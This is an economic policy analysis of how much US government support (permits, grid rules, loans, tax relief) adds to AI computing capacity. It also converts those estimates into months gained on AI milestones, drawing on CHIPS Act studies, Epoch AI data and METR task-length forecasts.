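The CHIPS Act is the closest comparison to data center support in scale and in the size of the companies it helped. By January 2025 the government had awarded up to $30.7 billion for 40 factory projects, on top of a large tax credit. Deng and Heng's *Tracking CHIPS Act Incentives* describes this as already crowding in private capital, citing more than $540 billion of announced investment. That total includes factories that companies would have built anyway and some they may never build.

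Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2026), in *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, studied the law's effect on jobs rather than investment. They compared counties that already had chip plants with similar counties that did not, and estimated that the law directly created 15,000 to 16,000 semiconductor jobs. Companies seem to have started hiring in 2021, when the Senate took up an earlier version of the law.

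Chodorow-Reich doubts that the comparison shows this. The counties without chip plants had almost no semiconductor workers, so they provide little evidence of what would have happened to the industry without the law. National employment in the industry rose by about 20,000 between May 2021 and the end of 2022, during a worldwide chip shortage, and then stopped growing. Companies received their first final awards only in late 2024. German chip employment followed nearly the same path as U.S. employment, once Chodorow-Reich removed jumps caused by changes in how Germany classifies factories.

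Some of the growth would therefore probably have happened without the law. Chodorow-Reich also suggests that the shortage may have made new factories necessary somewhere, while the promise of subsidies brought them to the United States. In that case, the law increased American capacity but added much less to the world's supply of chips. A subsidy for data centers could have the same result if it led a company to build a campus in Texas instead of Abu Dhabi.

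The law also gave companies a reason to delay investment. Local media reported that GlobalFoundries held back construction plans for a New York factory until Congress passed the law. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC delayed its second Arizona factory by at least a year and gave uncertainty about its award as one reason.

OpenAI's proposed tax credit for AI servers could cause similar delays. On $20 billion of hardware, the credit would be worth about $5.5 billion after accounting for the deductions the developer would lose. If the credit covered only later purchases, a developer expecting to earn $2 billion a year from the campus would gain by waiting a year or two for it. Congress could avoid this delay by covering purchases from the day it announced the plan.

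Companies can also change their plans in ways that make support look more effective. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that an award should be no more than about 4% of a project's cost. TSMC and Micron fell below that share by promising to invest more. The awards may have had little to do with those increases, since demand for AI chips was rising quickly and the administration was threatening tariffs on imported ones.

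### A model of computing subsidies

Some governments subsidize the use of computing power instead of the construction of data centers. Beijing, for example, has committed 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million) to help companies pay for computing power. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models this kind of subsidy. In the paper, two competing companies pay an AI developer to fine-tune its model, which means adapting it using their own data. The companies then sell the resulting products.

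The subsidy benefits consumers effectively only when computing and data preparation are fairly cheap. When either is expensive, the companies probably do so little fine-tuning that a subsidy wouldn't improve their products enough to justify its cost. A wasteful subsidy can therefore become worthwhile as computing gets cheaper.

This result applies to small companies that rent computing, such as makers of legal software. The model measures how much consumers gain from better products and does not cover data center construction or power shortages. The result therefore gives little support for subsidizing Google or OpenAI, but it suggests that governments considering computing vouchers should look at what else limits the companies they want to help, since a firm without usable data will gain little from cheaper computing.

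### Where support is most and least likely to add

Shared grid assets are among the best uses of public support because a new transmission line adds scarce grid capacity, while a subsidy to a developer usually increases demand for it. The main problem is getting customers and utilities to agree on who pays, so a rule that divides the cost may help more than a low-interest loan. Since large utilities would build many lines anyway, public credit should add the most investment where a line crosses several utilities' territory, or where it has to be built before the customers who will pay for it arrive.

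Support for borrowers with weak credit can also add investment, as the grant and guarantee studies suggest, but that investment may not increase total computing capacity. If a guarantee lets a young developer buy turbines that Google would otherwise have bought, one campus opens sooner and another later. The guarantee adds more if the borrower controls something that would otherwise sit idle, such as a site with a working grid connection. Public guarantees may also replace private support. Nvidia, Google and Broadcom already back weaker companies' debts in order to sell chips, and they would have less reason to take that risk if taxpayers offered to.

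Financial support is least likely to increase investment when it goes to a cash-rich company building on private land, because the company can already pay for nearly any campus it considers profitable. While power and chips remain scarce, estimates of the computing capacity added by public support should attribute very little to tax relief for companies like Microsoft and Amazon.

Faster permits and grid connections differ from financial support because even a company as rich as Google can't build without the required approvals. How much the country gains still depends on whether the region has spare power and where the chips would otherwise have gone.

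## Estimating the extra computing capacity

The computing capacity that government support adds is the difference between what companies have with the support and what they would have anyway. It can be estimated from the extra gigawatts of data centers that the support brings into use by a given date, minus the capacity of the chips that those data centers take from other sites.

### Growth without further support

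By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the computing capacity of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some of those chips had not yet been installed. If a chip takes three months to go from sale to use, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running, and if it takes six months, about 12 million were.

The stock of computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025 and has grown a little more slowly since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the latest yearly growth at 2.6-fold. New capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

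These figures are approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their peak number of 8-bit operations per second, which real workloads rarely reach, and most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Capacity for running AI agents also depends on memory and on links between chips, and it grew 4.6-fold in the same year that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

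Company spending has kept pace so far. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year. Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026.

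Epoch AI estimated in September that the 86 sites then on its list held 44% of the world's AI computing. The list now covers 99 sites with about 20 GW of facility power. If they hold a similar share, AI data centers worldwide use around 45 GW. Planned power is harder to add up because companies announce more than they build. OpenAI forecasts that it alone will have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. McKinsey, quoted by The Information, projects that data center demand could reach 156 GW by 2030.

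If the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and about 310 million at the end of 2028. Epoch AI's estimates for the Stargate campus in Milam County, Texas, imply a cost of about $13,000 per H100-equivalent, including the site and buildings. At that price, the growth in 2027 and 2028 would cost $3.4 trillion. If the stock instead doubled each year after 2026, it would reach 200 million at the end of 2028, and the growth would cost about $2 trillion, roughly two years of spending at the 2026 rate. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an older projection, has the stock reaching 100 million at the end of 2027, which is consistent with annual doubling.

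Two more doublings would bring the total to 800 million H100-equivalents in 2030, but there would probably not be enough power. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months, and the power capacity of the largest has doubled every ten. Computing per gigawatt has therefore grown by about 40% a year. Even if new chips reach 4 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt by 2030, 800 million would need 200 GW, well above McKinsey's figure. The estimates below use 200 million for the end of 2028 and a more cautious 500 million for the end of 2030. Both already include some effect of past government support, because they extrapolate from growth that such support contributed to.

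### How long each step takes

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how lead times grow with the amount a company invests in computing:

| Main step | Scale of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
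| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. Epoch AI expected this to slow growth, because investors would want to see returns from one stage before paying for the next. OpenAI's computing was then worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would be worth $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI thought longer lead times would push the date to about 2035.

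The one-year figure is a rough guide at best, because investors have not waited as long as that argument assumes and lead times can shrink. OpenAI planned to triple its computing spending to $50 billion in 2026, long before most of its new campuses could earn anything. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, and Epoch AI acknowledged that a tenfold increase in scale might add only about four months.

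Lead times are more useful for judging which support can add capacity by 2028. Large sites have taken a median of 2 to 2.5 years from land clearing to 1 GW, so a campus that reaches 1 GW at the end of 2028 would normally have started by the middle of 2026. Help given in 2027 can still speed up campuses already under construction, but campuses built only because of that help will mostly open after 2028. A new chip factory started in 2026 would add little capacity before 2030 or 2031.

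### The scarcest input sets the total

New AI capacity needs chips, sites with power, and money. The capacity that companies can add in a year is the smallest of these three amounts:

- the H100-equivalents that chipmakers deliver
- the gigawatts of new sites × 2.2 million
- the dollars available ÷ $13,000

The 2.2 million comes from Epoch AI's estimate that about 9 GW of planned Stargate capacity would power the equivalent of 20 million H100s.

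In a hypothetical year, chipmakers can deliver 100 million H100-equivalents, developers open 40 GW of sites, and investors offer $1.5 trillion. The sites can hold 88 million H100-equivalents and the money could pay for 115 million, so companies install 88 million and store the other 12 million. Each additional gigawatt of sites would let companies install another 2.2 million, until the stored chips ran out after about 5.5 GW. Further sites would then add nothing. More money would add nothing at any point unless it produced more sites.

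If chipmakers can deliver only 80 million chips, companies will add 80 million no matter how many more sites open, because the chips installed at a new campus would otherwise have gone to another. Extra sites may still increase capacity a little, since a company with spare power can keep old chips running instead of replacing them.

### What was scarcest in 2026

Chips were probably the scarcest input worldwide, and memory was the scarcest part of the chip supply. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Packaging limited output in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Memory then became the main limit and should remain so through 2027. All three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory had effectively sold out, and customers reportedly offered to pay for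 new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix.

Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of both components in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output. They could therefore get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but had almost nobody left to outbid for memory. Buyers have responded by ordering far ahead. Large technology companies had committed nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory by August 2026, according to *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026).

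Sites were also scarce. Some companies had chips but nowhere to install them, though others had sites and were still waiting for chips. Fitzgerald noted that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October because of delays in "third party capacity deliveries". Developers' willingness to pay extra for their own gas plants also suggests that sites were scarce. But rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, which would be surprising if large numbers of chips were sitting in warehouses for lack of power.

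The argument that money is the main limit is weaker, though it has gained support. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reported that some of Microsoft's rivals were turning more heavily to outside investors. These companies have so far been able to find such investors. According to Epoch AI, the investors and chip supplier behind Anthropic's $35 billion chip financing intend it to be the first deal in a program covering more than 20 GW through 2028. At the first deal's price, the program would cost about $700 billion.

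### Opening 0.8 GW a year early

The first phase of the Portsmouth campus in Ohio, due in 2028, would have 0.8 GW of facility power. If government support brought it forward by a full year, the gain would be

0.8 GW × 2.2 million × 1 year ≈ 1.8 million H100-equivalent-years.

An H100-equivalent-year is one H100's worth of computing used for a year. The result is an upper limit for two reasons. First, the ratio assumes the efficient chips expected in 2028, but a campus that opened in 2027 would have to start with older ones. Abilene, with chips from 2025, gets only about 0.8 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Second, the calculation assumes that no other site goes without chips as a result.

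| How much of the gain is additional | H100-equivalent-years added | Share of a 200 million stock in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.8 million | 0.9% |
| Half | 0.9 million | 0.4% |
| None | 0 | 0% |

Half of the gain would be additional if there were an even chance that the support caused the earlier opening, or if half the chips came from other sites. If both were true, a quarter would be.

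### Estimates for each form of support

Opening one campus early has only a temporary effect, but a rule that speeds up many projects can have a lasting one, because each new group of data centers opens sooner. Its effect at any date is roughly

extra gigawatts = gigawatts opened per year × share of projects affected × years saved.

According to Epoch AI, the US share of AI computing since 2022 is 72%. If the world adds 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and the United States gets that share, US developers would have to open about 33 GW of data centers that year. The estimates use a rounded figure of 30 GW a year through 2030. For example, the middle estimate for federal permits in 2028 is based on 20% of projects saving two months each, which gives 30 × 0.2 × 2/12 = 1 GW.

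The table shows extra US facility power in use at the end of each year. The numbers are illustrative judgments based on the evidence for each form of support, not published forecasts. Readers can replace any assumption they disagree with.

| Form of support | 2028 low | 2028 middle | 2028 high | 2030 low | 2030 middle | 2030 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convening | 0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
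| Federal permits | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 6 |
| Grid connection rules | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 9 |
| Federal land | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Loans and Japanese money for power | 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Tax relief | 0 | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Purchase commitments | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Sum | 0.3 | 2.7 | 11.2 | 0.8 | 8.5 | 31.5 |
| After removing overlap | 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 0.6 | 6 | 24 |

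About 8 GW of Stargate capacity outside Abilene is due around the end of 2028. The middle estimate for the effect of convening assumes that the White House launch brought this capacity forward by half a month, and the high estimate assumes two months. Those sites would have opened by 2030 anyway, so the launch adds capacity in 2030 only if it also helped later campuses.

The main time saving in federal permitting so far comes from the EPA's guidance on early construction. The 2028 estimates assume that 10%, 20% or 30% of projects save one, two or four months. By 2030, the 2026 permitting law could raise those figures to as much as six months for 40% of projects.

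Changes to grid connection rules could add more computing capacity by 2030 than any other form of support. FERC had not yet approved the reforms that grid operators proposed in November 2026, so few campuses opening by 2028 can benefit. The middle estimate for 2028 is that the changes save three months on 10% of projects. For 2030, the middle estimate is six months on 25% of projects, and the high estimate is nine months on 40%.

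The Paducah campus, on federal land, is not due for completion until 2031. The middle estimate for 2030 counts about a quarter of its 1.8 GW, and the high estimate counts all of it. The federal land estimates exclude Portsmouth's first phase because most of its buildings would be on private land.

A federal loan or Japanese money adds computing only if it brings power sooner and a data center uses that power. The middle estimate for 2028 counts a quarter of the output of the Palisades and Crane reactors as due to federal loans. For 2030 it adds a quarter of the Duane Arnold reactor's output and half of Portsmouth's first 2 GW of gas power. The high estimate for 2030 counts all of these, plus 2 GW from other power plants and transmission lines with federal loans.

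If purchases of data center equipment respond to tax relief as strongly as House and colleagues found for ordinary equipment, the federal write-off would add about 3.5% to purchases, or roughly 1 GW a year from 2027. The high estimate uses this figure. The middle estimate uses a tenth of it because chips and grid connections are scarce. State tax exemptions add nothing to the estimates because they mostly move data centers between states.

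For purchase commitments, the high estimate for 2028 is the power needed for Amazon and Nvidia's planned federal data centers. For 2030, the middle estimate assumes that PJM's purchase of new power delivers half of the 630 MW that PJM may need, and the high estimate assumes that it delivers half of 6,831 MW.

Adding the rows overstates the total, because a campus that gets its air permit three months sooner gains nothing if it is still waiting for a grid connection. The last line of the table subtracts about a quarter for such overlaps, but that fraction is a guess. The high total also requires every form of support to work unusually well, so it is closer to an upper limit than to a total with a one-in-ten chance of being reached.

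The true effect could be negative if canceling wind and solar loans, together with any local opposition that federal promotion provoked, prevented more capacity than the support added.

### US capacity and the world total

The next table converts the extra gigawatts into computing capacity at an assumed 2.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt in 2028 and 3 million in 2030, based on a mix of newer and older chips. One line counts only the chips that add to the world total because they would otherwise have been idle or unmade. Their share of the chips at the extra sites depends on how scarce memory might be. In 2028, it would be only 10% if memory is the main limit everywhere, but could be 70% if sites are the main limit. The percentages are higher for 2030 because chipmakers would have had time to expand in response to the extra demand.

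| | 2028 low | 2028 middle | 2028 high | 2030 low | 2030 middle | 2030 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at the extra sites (million H100-equivalents) | 0.4 | 4.4 | 18 | 1.8 | 18 | 72 |
| Chips that add to the world total | 10% | 30% | 70% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| World gain (million) | Under 0.1 | 1.3 | 12 | 0.4 | 9 | 58 |
| World gain (share of stock) | Under 0.1% | 0.7% | 6% | 0.1% | 2% | 12% |
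| US gain (million) | 0.2 | 2.2 | 14 | 0.8 | 12 | 62 |

The US gain is much smaller than the number of chips at the extra sites. In the middle case for 2028, those sites hold 4.4 million H100-equivalents, but 3.1 million come from other data centers. If the United States would have had 72% of those 3.1 million anyway, only about 0.9 million come from abroad. The other 1.3 million at the sites are new to the world, so the total US gain is 2.2 million. That would raise the US share of the world's AI computing from 72% to less than 73%.

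Government support could raise the US share more if other countries were competing strongly for the same chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that US projects already move faster than those in most other countries, and that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appeared to have less computing power than Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana. A chip that can't go to one American site will therefore often go to another. Carnegie also warned that the American lead was fragile, because grid limits and political opposition are growing and Gulf states are trying to attract developers with energy and capital. If states such as Texas kept blocking grid connections for years, federal help that kept projects in the country would raise the US share more, though not necessarily the world total.

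### One company and the whole industry

A campus that opens early can matter far more to its tenant than to the world. Epoch AI interprets OpenAI's forecast for the end of 2027 as perhaps 12 GW. An extra 0.8 GW would increase OpenAI's capacity by 7%, even if every chip would otherwise have gone to a competitor.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI computing capacity running worldwide at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most computing, which also include xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta, probably used less than half. Much of the rest ran smaller companies' models or systems such as those that choose advertisements. The leading developers can therefore keep growing for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. In Epoch AI's example, two companies start with 20% of the world's computing between them, and their share grows by a third each year. It doubles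 in about 2.5 years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

Anthropic's spending on computing is already growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Support that gives either company a site sooner could therefore increase the computing used for the most advanced models while chips are scarce, leaving less for other uses. Support that helped every developer equally would do much less for these two companies, because developers would then be bidding against one another for the same memory.

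## From extra computing capacity to earlier AI milestones

Extra computing capacity brings an AI milestone forward by as long as companies would otherwise have taken to build that capacity themselves. When capacity is growing quickly, that time is short.

### The conversion formula

Suppose capacity grows by a factor g each year, and government support makes it larger by a share x from some date on. Companies then reach every later level sooner by

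years gained = ln(1 + x) ÷ ln(g),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 10% more capacity and threefold growth, the gain is 0.095 ÷ 1.099 = 0.087 years, or about one month. At 2.2-fold growth it is about a month and a half, because the same 10% takes longer to build.

The formula assumes that the extra share lasts. If a new campus adds 10% to a company's capacity and the company then doubles everything else, the campus adds only 5%. A campus that would have been built anyway but opens a year early adds no extra capacity after its original opening date.

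Support that keeps growth from slowing is worth much more, because the gain grows each year. Suppose capacity would grow 1.8-fold a year without support and 2-fold with it. With support, companies would have 11% more capacity after one year (about two months ahead), 37% more after three years (six months ahead), and 69% more after five years (almost eleven months ahead). Grid rules that let developers connect more power every year could have this effect.

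### A model of task length

The formula gives dates for levels of computing, but not for what AI can do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) links computing to capabilities using a measure from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

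Their model has two equations. In the first, task length Y depends on the computing used for training, C, multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C).

In the second, algorithms improve at a rate that depends on the computing used for experiments, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ measures how much faster progress gets with more experiments. If experimental computing stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. If it keeps growing steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

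Task length and computing both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. This fits the two equations only if F is a power law, so that each tenfold increase in A × C multiplies task length by the same factor. If training and experiments keep their shares of total computing, the logarithmic growth rate of task length is then proportional to that of computing. Slowing the growth of computing from threefold to 1.7-fold a year would halve its logarithmic rate and so lengthen the doubling time of task length from seven months to 14.

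The model also supports the conversion formula. If task length is proportional to computing raised to some power, that power affects both the benefit of extra computing and the normal pace of progress, so it cancels out. If research computing triples every year, having ten percent more of it still brings milestones forward by about a month.

### The test and the forecast

To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer used nearly the same algorithms throughout its family, so the main difference was training computing, which varied by a factor of about 10,000. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in task length within the families, and 95% after the researchers adjusted for how efficiently developers had divided computing between model size and data. After the adjustment,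 models with ten times the training computing could complete tasks about 2.8 times as long.

This is fairly weak evidence. The comparison covers only two model families, the Qwen task lengths are inferred from other benchmarks, and the gains leveled off slightly for the largest models. Both families also came out before most developers were training models to reason at length, which has since brought large gains.

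For the forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which computing grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. It would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than the trend suggests. Delays are longer for longer tasks and higher reliability because more of the progress toward them happens after computing growth slows. If the leveling off in the test is real, even one-week tasks at 50% reliability would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

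Preventing part of such a slowdown could save several months. Suppose a milestone is four doublings of task length away when computing growth halves, so the wait rises from 28 months to 56. If government support restored a tenth of the lost growth, the wait would fall by five months, to 51. But OpenAI's projection is for spending, so faster permits would help if OpenAI expected construction times to limit its spending, and would do little if it expected to run short of money or customers.

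### Progress since the forecast

In the forecast, AI stays on its old trend until about 2028, but progress on benchmarks has been faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including METR's task length, and attributed it to reasoning models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR has also had growing trouble measuring the newest systems.

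AI looks less capable on work inside AI companies than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the lengths of tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or nearly three years at the old pace. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Measuring AI by benchmarks instead of real work can therefore change the estimated date of a milestone by far more than government support does.

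### Computing or research labor

In the main version of their model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress in algorithms depends on computing and not on research labor. In another version, which includes labor, halving the growth of computing slows the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%. There they assume that OpenAI's research labor grows with its staff, at 1.6-fold a year. If AI systems made research labor grow fourfold a year while computing tripled, the same formula would give a slowdown of only about 31%.

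Even that formula assumes that labor can partly replace computing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how far it can using two models, with opposite results. Labor and computing are good substitutes in the first model, but labor can hardly replace computing at all in the second, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on leading AI models.

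The difference depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for research and each useful experiment needs 1,000 of them for a month. The company can run 100 experiments a month, no matter how many ideas its AI systems produce. If better researchers can learn as much from experiments that use 100 chips each, it can run 1,000 experiments a month.

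If algorithms improve independently of computing, extra computing gains less time. A milestone then depends on two separate sources of progress, and the formula becomes

years gained = ln(1 + x) ÷ (ln(g) + ln(a)),

where a is the yearly improvement in algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate this improvement at 3.5-fold. With threefold growth in computing, 10% more capacity then gains half a month instead of a month. If AI research speeds up further, it gains even less.

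But AI systems that do research also need chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the AI research labor available to a company as depending on its computing and on how efficiently its AI systems use it. Some OpenAI researchers' coding agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day, according to Udinmwen. That would rent about 220 Nvidia chips around the clock at Axe Compute's price. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing for experiments, for training and for running AI systems as three separate possible bottlenecks, along with human labor and data. Replacing human researchers with AI would remove only the human labor bottleneck.

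The two equations may understate the importance of data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given result 12-fold, while better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Experiments can help developers choose data, but human experts and new sources can also improve the data without many more chips.

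### Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI

The strongest recent evidence that labor matters comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR concluded after an 11-week study that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the pace of progress doubles only if the growth rate of computing also doubles, for example from threefold to ninefold a year. The model could still be right if Anthropic's experimental computing had grown that much faster.

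The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, offers another explanation. The pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason, and AI agents were then too weak to have caused that. Anthropic's similar jump in late 2025 may be the same improvement arriving later. METR saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not, but this explanation makes the 80% figure look too high.

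OpenAI's own data show an even sharper change. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), includes OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

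This may be a one-time jump. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary research at once, and then used computing capacity it had been unable to exploit. If so, computing capacity did not limit OpenAI's pretraining for about two years, and more chips would have done little to improve it.

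Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Progress in that period came mostly from the later stages of training.

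On balance, this evidence counts against the strict rule that progress follows computing, but it does not show that AI labor can keep replacing chips. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports that researchers are running more experiments with AI help, but it expects overall progress to lag behind such measures because research has many possible bottlenecks.

### Timeline models

Whitfill and colleagues provide a web app that converts any path of computing over time, entered as dollars or calculations, into a path of task length. A user can enter one path with government support and one without, then compare the dates when each reaches a given task length. The app uses the proportional rule, so it can't show what happens if AI labor replaces computing.

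Other forecasts cover different milestones, and the dates of those milestones determine which government support could arrive in time. METR's *Notes* page summarizes Thomas Kwa's simple model of AI research automation, from February 2026. The newest forecast is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Source | Milestone | Date | Support that could arrive in time |
|---|---|---|---|
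| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team | 2027 | Help for campuses already under construction |
| OpenAI's goal | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Mostly the same |
| Kwa | 99% of AI research automated | About 2032 | Most current measures, including grid rules |
| Whitfill and colleagues | One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 2033 | Most current measures, including grid rules |

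Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast earlier mainly because of METR's findings at Anthropic, which they take to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched this speedup, the median date for the AI researcher was February 2027. Such a large miss may mean that the model was too cautious, but METR's estimate could also be too high. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

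### Months gained from government support

The table applies the conversion formula to the estimates of extra world capacity for 2028 and 2030, and to larger additions for comparison. The last column is closest to the growth assumed between 2028 and 2030.

| Extra capacity | Example | Months at 3-fold growth | Months at 2.2-fold | Months at 1.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | World, middle estimate for 2028 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
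| 2% | World, middle estimate for 2030 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 6% | World, high estimate for 2028 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 7% | 0.8 GW more for OpenAI at the end of 2027 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 10% | Illustration | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 12% | World, high estimate for 2030 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 25% | Illustration | 2.4 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| 100% | Illustration | 7.6 | 10.5 | 17.7 |

In the middle estimates, government support brings AI milestones forward by a few days in 2028 and by one to two weeks in 2030. The high estimate for 2030 is up to about three months. These figures assume that the extra share of computing capacity lasts and that algorithms improve in step with computing. If algorithms improve independently of computing, the gain at threefold growth is less than half as large.

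Timing reduces the gain further for early milestones. Capacity that opens in 2030 can't hasten a milestone reached in 2028, and even a campus that opens in time needs months to train a model. If Lifland and colleagues are right that the milestone will be reached in 2027, the permit and grid changes of 2026 will have almost no effect on when it happens. They will matter more if progress slows and the milestone isn't reached until the 2030s.

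The gain also depends on what companies do with the chips. Suppose OpenAI has 12 GW at the end of 2027, uses half of it for research and training, and gains another 0.8 GW. If it splits the new capacity the same way, it reaches each later level of research capacity about three weeks earlier, assuming threefold annual growth. If it uses all of the new capacity for research, the gain is about six weeks. If it uses the new capacity only to serve customers, it gains no time directly, though the revenue may pay for research later. Capacity that goes to companies other than the leading developers does little for the most advanced models.

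AI companies could also decide not to use extra capacity to move faster. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If such a limit determined when a company could train its next model, opening a campus early would not make that model arrive sooner.

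## Facilitation compared with a state-run project

Government support has added little computing capacity partly because private companies were already building so much. A government that wanted a larger effect could set up a state-run project instead. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar program for AI.

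### The same $100 billion spent two ways

A fair comparison of facilitation and a state-run project gives both the same public money and starting date. Suppose Congress provides $100 billion in January 2027. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so a state-run project could build 3.3 GW, enough for about 7 million H100-equivalents.

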